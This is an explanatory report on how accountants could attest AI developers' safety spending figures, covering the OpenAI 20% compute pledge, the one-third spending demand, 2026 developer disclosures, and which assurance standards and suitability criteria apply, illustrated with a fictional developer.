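# Suitable criteria for auditing AI safety spending

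## What it means to attest a figure, and what AI developers have claimed about safety spending

Attesting a figure means issuing an assurance report on it. In assurance work, an independent professional examines a statement that someone else has made, gathers evidence about it, and reports in writing on whether readers can rely on it. The best-known form is the audit of a company's accounts, but accountants also provide assurance on other subjects. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes greenhouse gas emissions, anti-bribery procedures and the cost savings of public bodies among its examples.

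AI safety spending is a candidate for such a report. The phrase means, roughly, what a developer of AI systems says it spends to make those systems less likely to cause harm. A company has made a pledge about such spending, scientists have made demands about it, and in 2026 developers published measurements close to it. There is no agreement on which costs count. The salary of a researcher who studies how to stop a model from deceiving its users presumably does. The costs of testing a product before launch and protecting a model from theft might also count. Because these choices can change the total a great deal, an accountant who wants to attest the figure faces a problem even before examining the developer's records.

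### The parts of an assurance engagement

Suppose a supermarket chain announces that it gave away 400 tonnes of surplus food last year. The chain is the *responsible party* because it is accountable for the donations. The donations themselves are the *underlying subject matter*, and the 400 tonnes is the reported figure, which the standards call "subject matter information". The *intended users* are the food banks, councils and shoppers who might act on that figure. The *practitioner* is an accountant independent of the chain who issues a written report with a conclusion.

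That leaves the *criteria*, the rules that turn a year of crates into one number, which are the obstacle to auditing AI safety spending. For the food donations, the criteria determine whether the weight includes packaging, bread that a food bank threw out on arrival, or vegetables that went to a pig farm. The chain arrives at 400 tonnes under generous rules and perhaps 310 under strict ones, and neither total is wrong in itself. The general international standard for this work is ISAE 3000 (Revised), which Malaysian practitioners use as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015). Under it, a misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and what a proper application of the criteria would give. Without criteria, the practitioner has nothing to check the 400 tonnes against.

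Two honest people can also choose different criteria for the same thing. In ICAEW's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Either could work if the criteria are *suitable*, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions are not suitable criteria. The criteria must also be available to users, and a practitioner who expects that they won't be should not accept the work.

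Practitioners offer three services relevant to a figure like this. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner does enough work to give a positive opinion, for instance that the chain prepared the 400-tonne figure properly under its published rules. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and states only whether anything came to light to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed beforehand, such as matching thirty delivery notes to the food banks' receipts, and reports the result of each without an overall conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text does not classify this last service as assurance. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa, so moving from reasonable to limited assurance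 does not solve the problem of a badly defined figure.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed 20% of the compute it had secured to date to that problem over the next four years. (Compute is processing power: in practice, specialised chips and time on them.)

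The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote on X that his team had at times struggled for compute. A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people who knew the team's work, that it had never received close to 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company.

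The reporting is decent evidence that the team was short of resources, especially since Leike said so publicly. It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had so few fixed terms.

The size of "the 20% commitment" depends on what the 20% is a percentage of. "Secured" could mean chips already running, or it could include chips under contract for later delivery. "To date" fixes the base at July 2023, which matters more than anything else in the sentence if the company grows quickly. For example, if a hypothetical developer had secured 100,000 chips in mid-2023 and ran a million of the same kind four years later, it would have to set aside 20,000 chips under the 2023 wording, or 2% of the later fleet. Altman's version omits "to date", so on its natural reading the same developer would have to set aside 200,000 chips, ten times as many.

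The pledge's period is also unclear. Four years from July 2023 end in July 2027, so on a literal reading the deadline has not yet passed. The wording allows an even share every year, or almost nothing for three years and a great deal in the fourth. An accountant examining the first ten months could have measured what the team received but could not have called it a shortfall, because the pledge set no amount due by then.

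OpenAI's 2023 announcement and Altman's description a year later also differ on what the compute was for. The announcement tied it to the alignment of superintelligence, and described the team's work as additional to what OpenAI was already doing to make its current products safer. Altman's phrase, "safety efforts across the entire company", includes work on those products. A filter that blocks dangerous questions to ChatGPT would therefore count under Altman's description but not under the 2023 announcement. A practitioner would have to determine which text is the commitment before assessing whether OpenAI kept it.

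### The demand for one third

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which appeared in Science in May 2024 after a first version in October 2023, described this as comparable to what those companies and funders spend on making AI systems more capable.

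This demand concerns money, whereas OpenAI's pledge concerned compute, and a developer could satisfy either one while failing the other. It is also a norm for a whole industry, so a useful definition would have to give comparable results at companies with very different accounts, which "AI R&D budget" does not. Nearly all research spending might qualify at a company that does little besides build AI models, but at a search or social media company, someone has to decide how much of the research budget is for AI. The phrase also leaves open whether the cost of a new data centre counts when the company buys it, as its chips wear out, or only for the hours that researchers use it. Each choice changes the total budget, and therefore how much money makes up a third of it.

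"Budget" may mean planned or actual spending. The demand does not specify a period, though a year is the obvious one. If a third of the budget goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, the ratio is one to two, which is a loose use of "comparable". If the two amounts are meant to be roughly equal, some of the budget must go to something else, which the demand does not identify.

The largest gap is in "safety and ethical use". The research problems that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors list include making systems honest and robust in unfamiliar situations, which paying customers also want. A developer could in good faith count much of its ordinary product improvement as safety work and reach the proposed third without hiring another safety researcher. This doesn't count against the proposal as advocacy, since its purpose was to say how large the effort should be, but it means that nobody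 could audit compliance with the proposal as it stands.

### What developers disclose now

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is known to have published a figure for its safety spending or a definition of it. Their public statements about resources devoted to safety are mostly about compute and working time.

Anthropic came closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that the public should be able to follow, among other things, how a developer allocates its compute. Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research compute during one sampled week of July, and 12% of the compute behind research carried out by AI. Anthropic described the figures as conservative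 because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability compute.

This is much better specified than the 2023 pledge. It has a base (compute for AI research and development), a rule for ties, and a period, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives as 13 to 20 July. Infobae also describes the safety work as things such as alignment (getting systems to act as people intend), interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) and evaluations. A practitioner would still have questions, because "such as" leaves the list open and an evaluation can test for danger or for product quality, often both in the same run. A week is also a short sample, since one large training run starting or finishing could shift the percentage noticeably.

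The 6% is also a share of compute rather than of spending. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A company whose safety researchers mostly read, argue and write would devote a small share of its compute to safety but a larger share of its payroll. The 6% therefore cannot establish whether Anthropic meets the one-third demand. The article also reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standardised method for such measurements.

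Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". This changed the figure's meaning, because monitoring means watching what AI systems do while they run, which is much narrower than safety work. The article also presented 6% and 12% as a range, but the 12% applies only to research that AI carries out. Two competent news agencies covered the same announcement but gave readers different accounts of which activity the percentages measured and what they were percentages of.

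OpenAI has also published other kinds of figures. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is easy to confuse with the 20% in the 2023 pledge, but an overhead is measured against the other work rather than the total. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to 100 units of other work, it makes up 20 out of 120, or just under 17% of the total, and only for the work that OpenAI monitors in this way. A definition of safety spending would also have to settle whether monitoring one's own systems counts, or is simply a cost of running them responsibly. In November, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that documented workweeks in its Safety and Alignment area rose by 77% from January to September, through new hires and researchers who moved over from other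 work. This growth rate is good evidence of a change in direction, but the budget it implies depends heavily on the size of the base. The growth rate also depends on how OpenAI labelled the work of the researchers who moved.

A prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, would be a natural place to state safety spending in dollars. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, drawing on Reuters' review of Anthropic's draft prospectus, reported that the company had not disclosed how much it had spent on safety research, though it told investors that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. No safety spending figure is known from that version, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from commentary and news summaries. In *Anthropic Files Its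 S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the newsletter writer thezvi lists ten takeaways, which include Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety but no spending figure. He also notes that many amounts were blank in his copy, so a later amendment may contain more.

The numbers disclosed in the public filing are easy to misuse. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Taking 6% of that, about $540 million, would not give Anthropic's safety budget, because the 6% applies to research compute in one week of July, after the half-year had ended, and Anthropic's computing bill also covers running Claude for customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a commitment of $200 million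 to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies. This might count as safety spending if safety means preventing harm to society, but not if it means controlling models.

OpenAI's filing is even less useful because it was confidential, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* said in December that the company might list in 2027. Anthropic has gone public, raising $81 billion, so its first annual report as a listed company is the next document worth checking.

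Outside assessors have not supplied the missing information. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, none of which is safety spending. The closest indicators cover technical safety research and support for external safety research, but a panel of seven experts grades these on what companies did rather than what they spent. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, too early to include Anthropic's compute figures.

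Newer proposals instead measure capability work and try to limit it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to log every use of compute and publish the split between capability work and the rest. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for that split but acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. The share that doesn't go to capability work can't all be counted as safety, because it includes other uses of compute. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, capability research takes 20% of a developer's compute, and 51% goes to serving customers.

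## Choosing which professional standard applies

Before examining a safety spending figure, a practitioner has to decide which professional standard applies, and this depends mainly on the form of the figure. A sum of money may count as an item from the accounts, in which case the standards for audits apply. A share of computing time or of staff falls under the more general standard, ISAE 3000.

Northmere, a fictional AI developer, spent $600 million on research and development last year: $400 million on compute, $160 million on 400 research staff, and $40 million on everything else. By its own definition, $90 million of this went to safety: $40 million for the 100 people in its safety teams, $40 million for compute, and $10 million for grants to outside researchers. Northmere could publish the $90 million figure, or it could say that safety took 15% of its research spending, 10% of its research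 compute (16 million of 160 million chip-hours), or 25% of its research staff.

### The boundary between ISAE 3000 and an audit

ISAE 3000 covers assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, historical financial information means information about past events or conditions that is expressed in financial terms, relates to a particular organisation and is "derived primarily from that entity's accounting system". Northmere's chip-hours and headcount aren't in financial terms, so they belong under ISAE 3000. So does a safety budget for next year, because it isn't about the past. The one-third demand would too, if it refers to planned spending.

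The $90 million is harder to classify. Northmere's ledger has a separate payroll code for the safety teams and an invoice or payment record for each grant, so $50 million comes straight from the accounting system. For compute, the ledger shows only a $400 million bill, and Northmere assigns 10% of it to safety using engineers' logs of which jobs ran on which chips. The definition doesn't specify what percentage must come from the accounting system for the total to come "primarily" from it. A practitioner could decide that the total qualifies because every dollar began as a ledger entry and the logs only divide one bill, or that it doesn't because the logs determine almost half of the result. The case for an audit would be much weaker if Northmere's safety researchers worked in product teams and the company estimated their hours from a survey, since only the $10 million in grants would then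 come straight from the ledger.

If the $90 million does count as historical financial information, the relevant audit standard is ISA 805, which covers audits of a single financial statement or a specific item in one. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the Irish version as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 805* (2026). Safety spending is not a line in Northmere's accounts, but that may not rule out an audit. The standard's examples include a schedule of payments on a leased property and a schedule of employee bonuses, both of which group costs that share a purpose. However, nothing outside Northmere identifies its safety work in the way a lease identifies the property.

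An audit also needs a financial reporting framework, the accounting rules that serve as its criteria. Ordinary accounting rules do not define safety spending, so Northmere would need a special purpose framework. *ISA 800 (Revised)*, from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, defines this as a framework designed for the financial information needs of specific users. A regulator that wrote a definition of safety spending for its own use would clearly be a specific user. The general public does not fit that description well, which is a good reason to prefer ISAE 3000 for a figure that a developer publishes voluntarily.

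Under ISA 805, an auditor who does not also audit the company's full accounts must first decide whether the narrower audit is practicable. IAASA explains that such an auditor often lacks the necessary understanding of the company and its controls, and may suggest another type of engagement. In practice, this favours the firm that already audits the developer. An audit also provides reasonable assurance only. Limited assurance on historical financial information comes from a review, which has separate standards, while ISAE 3000 covers both levels.

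The auditor may also need a lower materiality threshold than for the full accounts. An error of $15 million is 2.5% of Northmere's research spending but about 17% of its safety figure. If the auditor has given an adverse opinion on the full accounts (that they are materially and pervasively wrong) or declined to give any opinion on them, it can give a clean opinion on the safety figure only if the law does not forbid it, the two reports do not appear together, and the figure is not a major portion of the accounts.

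The missing definition is a problem under either standard. Under ISA 805, an auditor must decide whether the framework is acceptable, including whether it will produce enough disclosure for users to understand the figure. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must conclude that the criteria are suitable. If it is unclear which standard applies, the practitioner can use ISAE 3000 and still take guidance from the audit standards.

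### Ratios and other mixed figures

Northmere's 15% is a ratio of two dollar amounts from the same ledger. No known rule in the main standards settles whether such a ratio is historical financial information. The nearest guidance comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States.

PCAOB's *AS 3305*, its standard on special audit reports, includes a model report on royalties that a manufacturer owes under a licence. The auditor gives one opinion on both the number of engines produced and the royalties due on them. An audit can therefore cover a physical count, at least where the dollar amount depends on it. The model report also discloses that the manufacturer interpreted the licence as excluding engines scrapped during production but including engines scrapped after customers returned them. Northmere would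 need similar disclosures about its compute logs.

AS 3305 also covers ratios in loan agreements, which often require a borrower to keep enough short-term assets to cover its short-term debts. The auditor doesn't give an opinion on the ratio but, after auditing the borrower's accounts, may state that they found nothing that suggested a breach of the agreement's accounting terms. This statement is useful to a lender, but it is a by-product of an audit done for another purpose and gives too little assurance to support a headline percentage.

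Both examples depend on a contract, which limits their use for safety spending. Under AS 3305, an auditor must restrict the report on an item to the company and the other parties to the contract when the contract's accounting rules depart from recognised ones. The PCAOB's reason is that the parties developed those rules only for themselves. A lab and a funder who agreed on a definition of safety spending could use such a report, but the lab could not offer it to the public as assurance.

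For a published ratio, ISAE 3000 is the safer choice. If users specifically want an audit, the developer could instead prepare a schedule of the two dollar amounts, have its auditor report on that, and let readers calculate the ratio. Either way, the practitioner has to check that both amounts are drawn from the same categories of spending. Suppose Northmere's audited accounts put the $10 million of grants under administration, which leaves $590 million as research and development. Dividing $90 million by $590 million gives 15.3%, but this counts the grants in the numerator and not in the denominator. Excluding them from both gives $80 million divided by $590 million, or 13.6%.

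A developer may also publish several figures together. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on different aspects of the reported information, and the level of assurance can differ between them. A practitioner could give reasonable assurance on Northmere's staff share, where payroll records are good, and limited assurance on its compute share.

### The American standards

In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes separate standards for audits (AU-C) and attestation (AT-C). O'Reilly's *AU-C 805 Special Considerations* describes the counterpart to ISA 805, which also covers single statements and specific items. AU-C 800 covers special purpose frameworks, and Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to auditor reporting standards* gives the cash and tax bases of accounting as examples. Both bases are methods for keeping a whole set of accounts, not for defining one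 contested category of cost.

Figures outside the audit standards come under the AT-C sections, which practitioners combine. AT-C 105 contains the common concepts and applies to every attestation engagement. To it the practitioner adds the section for the type of service, as Journal of Accountancy's *Issuance of attestation standards completes clarity project* (2016) explains. ISAE 3000 was the foundation for AT-C 105, 205 and 210, so the American and international rules are close relatives. For Northmere, the choices would be:

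- AT-C 205, an examination based on the company's assertion. Northmere measures its safety spending and states in writing that the figure follows its published definition. The practitioner then gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. This is the usual choice when a developer wants strong support for its own number.
- AT-C 206, a direct examination. The practitioner does the measuring, and Northmere makes no assertion about the result. This would suit a regulator or a board that wants a figure from a developer that has never calculated one.
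- AT-C 210, a review. Its limited assurance may be enough for a first year of reporting.
- AT-C 215, agreed-upon procedures. One step might be to trace the 100 safety staff to payroll.

AT-C 206 is newer than the others, but it does not avoid the definition problem. Daisley (2021), in *Providing flexibility to CPAs performing attestation examinations*, explains that the AICPA introduced it partly because companies can struggle to make assertions about new and complex subjects. AI safety spending fits that description, but the company, or whoever hires the practitioner, still has to select the criteria and determine that they are suitable. The practitioner must also ask why the company has not measured the subject itself, or why it will not take responsibility for its measurement. A developer that had an internal safety total but refused to take responsibility for it would therefore have to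 explain why.

Some subjects need a third layer, and O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* lists two that could matter here. AT-C 315 covers compliance, so it would apply if a law or contract required Northmere to spend a certain share on safety and the practitioner reported on whether it had. AT-C 305 covers prospective financial information, such as next year's safety budget.

The PCAOB's general attestation standard, *AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, is an AICPA text that the AICPA has since replaced. It covers examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, and its permitted subjects include performance measurements, so a compute share could qualify. It has no separate section for direct examinations, but a practitioner without a written assertion from the company may still report on the subject. In that case, the practitioner should restrict who can use the report.

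A developer listed in the United States must have its accounts audited under PCAOB standards, but a voluntary report on safety spending would more likely follow the AICPA's. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents firms that audit public companies, wrote that its members were seeking to meet growing demand for reports under the AICPA's attestation standards on subjects beyond financial statements (CAQ, 2022). The PCAOB's AT 101 would apply if a securities rule or the terms of the engagement required a report under PCAOB standards.

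### Changes to the American standards

The AICPA is revising many of its attestation standards. On 26 February 2026, its Auditing Standards Board proposed new versions of AT-C 105, 205 and 210, along with two new sections on sustainability information, AT-C 325 for examinations and AT-C 330 for reviews. A second draft on 25 March proposed matching amendments to the remaining sections, including 206 and 215, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Comments on both drafts closed on 30 June. The latest known step is the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026), from July, which reports 23 responses.

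In its completed copy of AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), the accounting firm RSM objected that the drafts contradict each other on who must determine that the criteria for a direct examination are appropriate. AT-C 206 would leave this to either the company or the party that hires the practitioner, while the new AT-C 105 would give it to the hiring party. RSM wants the hiring party to be responsible in both. A regulator that commissioned a direct examination of Northmere would then have to determine that the definition of safety spending was appropriate, even if Northmere had written it.

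The proposed rules are not urgent for a developer reporting now. According to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*, they would take effect for engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, although practitioners could adopt them early. Until then, the current sections apply.

### Whether safety spending is sustainability information

The proposed AT-C 325 and 330 draw on ISSA 5000, the new international standard for assurance on sustainability information. The international board approved ISSA 5000 in September 2024 and issued it that November. It takes effect for periods beginning on or after December 2026, according to the *NZAuASB Board Meeting Agenda* (2024) from XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter. For a developer whose financial year is the calendar year, the first year it covers is 2027. Until now, assurance on a sustainability report has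 been a standard example of work under ISAE 3000.

No standard-setter is known to have ruled on whether AI safety spending counts as sustainability information, but there is a reasonable argument that it does. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* explains that sustainability criteria may concern the effects of a company's products and services on society or the economy. Harm from an AI system is such an effect, and money spent to prevent it is part of the company's response. However, spending is an input, and Northmere's $90 million does not show that its models do less harm. Some of what developers call safety work, such as protecting a model from theft, is also hard to distinguish from ordinary security.

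The choice of standard may depend more on where the figure appears than on this argument. If Northmere includes its safety spending in a sustainability report and engages a practitioner to assure the whole report, ISSA 5000 is the natural standard for everything in it. If Northmere publishes the figure alone, with its own definition and no reference to sustainability rules, ISAE 3000 fits better.

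Under the American proposals, classifying safety spending as sustainability information would change both the work a review requires and the types of examination available. A practitioner reviewing sustainability information would have to learn about the company's internal controls and identify risks for each disclosure, which is more than an ordinary AT-C 210 review involves. The proposals would also rule out direct examinations under AT-C 206, which Daisley had suggested as a possibility for sustainability information, because an examination under the new sections requires the company's assertion. A developer unwilling to make an assertion would have a reason to argue that its safety spending is not sustainability information.

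### Standards by type of figure

The table assumes that Northmere publishes the figure outside a sustainability report and wants a conclusion on it. If Northmere wants only findings, without a conclusion, the American section is AT-C 215 in every row.

| Type of figure | Northmere's figure | International standard | AICPA standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $90 million | ISA 805 if the amount comes primarily from the ledger and the definition serves specific users; otherwise ISAE 3000 | AU-C 805 on the same conditions; otherwise AT-C 105 with 205, 206 or 210 |
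| Ratio of dollar amounts | 15% of research spending | ISAE 3000; ISA 805 is possible for a schedule of the two amounts | AT-C 105 with 205, 206 or 210; AU-C 805 is possible for the schedule |
| Compute hours | 16 million chip-hours, or 10% of research compute | ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 with 205, 206 or 210 |
| Headcount | 100 people, or 25% of research staff | ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 with 205, 206 or 210 |

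## Testing whether a definition of safety spending meets the standard

Whichever standard applies, the practitioner has to test the definition before accepting the work. Paragraph 24 of ISAE 3000 makes this a precondition. The practitioner decides whether the criteria are suitable based on a discussion with the company and a preliminary understanding of the job. Paragraph 41 requires the practitioner to judge this again during planning, when they know more.

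Suppose Northmere publishes one sentence on its website, "we spent 15% of our research budget on AI safety", and asks an accounting firm for an assurance report on it. The company divided $90 million by $600 million to get 15%, but readers see only the sentence.

IRBA's *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018), a guide from South Africa's audit regulator, recommends that before assessing the criteria, practitioners check that the underlying subject matter is identifiable and capable of consistent measurement. In its example, a practitioner may be unable to identify the subject matter of a company's claim to have the highest customer satisfaction in its industry, because companies can measure satisfaction in several ways. The term "AI safety" is equally open to interpretation, but the underlying costs are easier to identify because Northmere's salaries, chip-hours and grants all leave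 records. A definition that specifies which of these costs count makes the subject matter identifiable, so most of the test concerns the definition.

### The international and American lists

Paragraph 24 of ISAE 3000 lists five qualities that suitable criteria must have, and paragraph A45 defines them. (Paragraphs numbered with an A are guidance, which explains the standard's requirements without adding to them.) The PCAOB's *Attest Engagements* lists four qualities. CGMA, a programme for management accountants that the AICPA helps to run, lists the same four for the AICPA's standards.

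| ISAE 3000 | What ISAE 3000 asks for | American counterpart | How the American wording differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The figure helps intended users make decisions | Relevance | The criteria must be relevant to the subject matter |
| Completeness | The figure leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions | Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing that would alter a conclusion about the subject matter |
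| Reliability | Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Measurability | Almost the same |
| Neutrality | The figure is free from bias | Objectivity | The criteria are free from bias |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the figure | None | A separate rule restricts who may use the report |

The international definitions of relevance and completeness refer to what users need for their decisions, while the American ones refer to the subject matter. A practitioner working under ISAE 3000 therefore has to identify the users of Northmere's figure, and what they might do with it, before judging relevance or completeness.

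The American list doesn't include understandability. Instead, if outsiders would probably misread a set of criteria, such as the payment terms in a lease, the PCAOB has the practitioner restrict the report to people who helped write the criteria or can be presumed to understand them. This works for a lease but would not work for a claim on Northmere's website, which anyone can read.

The PCAOB accepts that more than one set of criteria can be suitable for the same subject, so Northmere and a competitor could define safety spending differently and both receive clean reports. Readers still couldn't compare the two percentages. Ranking developers, or holding them all to the one-third demand, would require a shared definition. Two different definitions would not be relevant to that purpose, even if each were suitable on its own.

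### No boundary, no denominator, no rule for shared costs

Northmere's definition is weakest on reliability. The PCAOB expects criteria to be precise enough that competent people using them would ordinarily get "materially similar measurements". Two accountants applying this definition with full access to Northmere's ledger would probably get materially different totals.

An accountant would first need to know which work counts. Northmere includes its $10 million of grants to outside researchers, but an accountant could reasonably take "we spent on AI safety" to mean only Northmere's own research, which gives $80 million, or 13.3%. Suppose Northmere also spent $12 million of its other research costs on protecting its models from theft and did not count this as safety. An accountant who counted it as well as the grants would get $102 million, or 17%. Northmere's sentence allows both readings.

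"Research budget" is no clearer. Northmere divides its safety spending by everything it spent on research and development. If $150 million of that total was compute for training its next commercial model, the company could argue that this was a product cost and that its research budget was only $450 million. The same $90 million of safety spending would then be 20% of the budget instead of 15%.

The sentence also has no rule for shared costs. Suppose half of Northmere's $40 million of safety compute went on tests before a product launch, and each test measured both dangerous behaviour and ordinary product quality. Counting the whole $20 million as safety gives 15%, counting half gives 13.3%, and counting none gives 11.7%. Any of the three might be defensible if a written rule supported it.

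Combining these choices produces a much wider range. An accountant who excluded the grants and the shared tests would report 10%. One who included the tests, the grants and the protection against theft, and used the smaller budget, would report 22.7%. For laws and regulations that companies want to use as criteria, ICAEW suggests checking whether two materially different versions of the same information could both count as "properly prepared". If they could, the rule is probably too vague. Northmere's sentence fails this check because it allows both 10% and 22.7%.

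Some variation is acceptable. The standards ask for "reasonably consistent" results and don't set a percentage, and the PCAOB expects a wider range for forecasts than for hard data. That helps a developer that publishes next year's safety budget more than one that reports last year's spending. Northmere's payroll and grants are hard data. The split of a test between safety and product quality is softer, so a practitioner might tolerate some disagreement there, but it should come from applying a rule to difficult cases rather than from having no rule. (One way to find out is to have several people classify the same sample of work and measure how often they agree.)

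Paragraph A46 of ISAE 3000 excludes vague descriptions of expectations and of "judgments of an individual's experiences", so Northmere probably could not rely on its researchers' own sense of what counts as safety work. If it asked them how much of the past year felt like safety work, their answers would be judgements of this kind, however precisely Northmere totalled them. A timesheet would be better evidence if it required staff to apply a written definition to specific tasks, since someone else could then check the entries.

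### What readers need to see

Completeness and understandability depend more on what Northmere publishes with the figure. The sentence omits the year, the fact that almost half of the $90 million comes from engineers' logs of compute use, and whether Northmere has changed its method since the previous report. A change of method could easily matter to an investor, because a rise from 12% to 15% means little if the company started counting grants in between.

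Under ISAE 3000, complete criteria include rules for presentation and disclosure where these matter. IRBA adds that they should describe every source of data used in the measurement. For Northmere, these sources are the payroll codes, the compute logs and the grant payments. Without such a list, the company could leave out inconvenient data, for instance that a team moved from safety to product work in March but kept its old payroll code, and the practitioner would have no rule for calling this an error.

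ICAEW describes understandable criteria as leading to clear conclusions "not subject to significantly different interpretations". One reader may take "AI safety" to mean preventing a loss of control over powerful systems, while another thinks of filters that stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, and both would believe they understood the 15%. A specialist regulator might know from its own forms what Northmere means. Under paragraph A47 of ISAE 3000, criteria can suit a regulator without suiting a broader group of users.

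These qualities can conflict. A developer could make its figure more reliable with a long manual that classifies every kind of research task, but few members of the public would read it. IRBA matches the complexity of the measurement to the users' needs and knowledge. For a figure meant for the public, this probably means a short definition that most readers can follow, with the detailed rules available to anyone who wants to check them.

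### A definition chosen by the party it flatters

Northmere wrote its own definition, and a higher figure makes it look better, but this alone does not disqualify the definition. Paragraph A48 of ISAE 3000 allows criteria designed for a particular engagement, and the PCAOB allows criteria developed by the client. In both cases the practitioner has to test the criteria against the list of qualities. Criteria set by law or by a recognised expert body are presumed suitable, but that presumption does not cover Northmere's definition.

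A precise definition can still be biased. Suppose Northmere counted the salary of every researcher who attended its annual one-day course on AI safety, and 300 of its 400 researchers did so. At an average of $400,000 each, their salaries would add $120 million, bringing safety spending, with the compute and the grants, to $170 million, or 28.3% of the research budget. The definition is reliable, because any two accountants would reach the same total from the attendance list. But it isn't neutral, because it counts a year of product research as safety research if the researcher attended the course. IRBA makes the same point about a company that defines a resolved complaint as a returned phone call. The company can count the calls accurately, but the definition slants the result in its favour.

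Most bias will be harder to spot than this. Paragraph A56 of ISAE 3000 directs the practitioner to consider who selected the criteria, how much judgement is needed to apply them, and how much scope for bias this leaves. The paragraph concerns whether the engagement has a "rational purpose", which is a separate precondition from suitable criteria. Under A56, such a purpose is more likely if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to. Northmere's definition does badly on these points because the company chose it alone and left itself free to decide every difficult case.

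When a company has developed its own criteria, IRBA suggests that the practitioner look into, among other things, whether more suitable criteria were available, why the company did not use them, why it did not involve users, and whether the figure affects managers' pay. At Northmere, the practitioner could also ask whether the finance team calculated several versions before publishing one. A spreadsheet with results of 11.7%, 13.3% and 15%, and an email choosing the last, would be a good reason to examine the definition much more closely, though it would not prove that 15% was wrong.

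Under paragraph A50, criteria designed for a particular engagement are not suitable if they result in a figure or an assurance report that misleads the intended users. Publishing a definition therefore does not always make it suitable. If Northmere explained its course-attendance rule in a footnote, a careful reader could work out what the 28.3% meant, but most people would take the headline figure as the share of research devoted to safety. A practitioner could reasonably reject the definition for that reason.

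Under the same paragraph, it is desirable for the intended users, or the party hiring the practitioner, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. This is simple when a lender and a borrower agree on a formula. But nobody can acknowledge the criteria on behalf of the public, and an acknowledgement from Northmere would be worth little because the figure makes Northmere look good. Paragraph A16 partly solves this problem by providing that, where a report will have a very broad readership, the intended users may be limited to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. Northmere could show a draft definition to some of its investors, a regulator and a few outside safety researchers, and publish their objections. This would give the practitioner evidence that someone other than Northmere had looked for weaknesses in the definition, though it would not by itself make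 the definition neutral.

### The objection that spending is only an input

A critic might accept all of these repairs and still consider the figure useless, because spending is an input and people want to know whether Northmere's systems are safe. The company could waste its $90 million on poor research while a competitor made a more important discovery with a tenth of the money.

IRBA's example of returned phone calls supports this objection. IRBA considers the number of calls to unhappy customers unlikely to be a relevant measure of customer satisfaction, because a call may not resolve the complaint. Similarly, spending on safety may not make AI systems safer.

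Price changes make the problem worse. If the cost of compute halved, Northmere could run the same research for $400 million instead of $600 million. Its safety spending would fall from $90 million to $70 million, because its safety compute would cost $20 million instead of $40 million while the safety teams and grants would cost the same as before. But its safety share would rise from 15% to 17.5%, and a reader who treated the percentage as a measure of effort would mistake this for an improvement.

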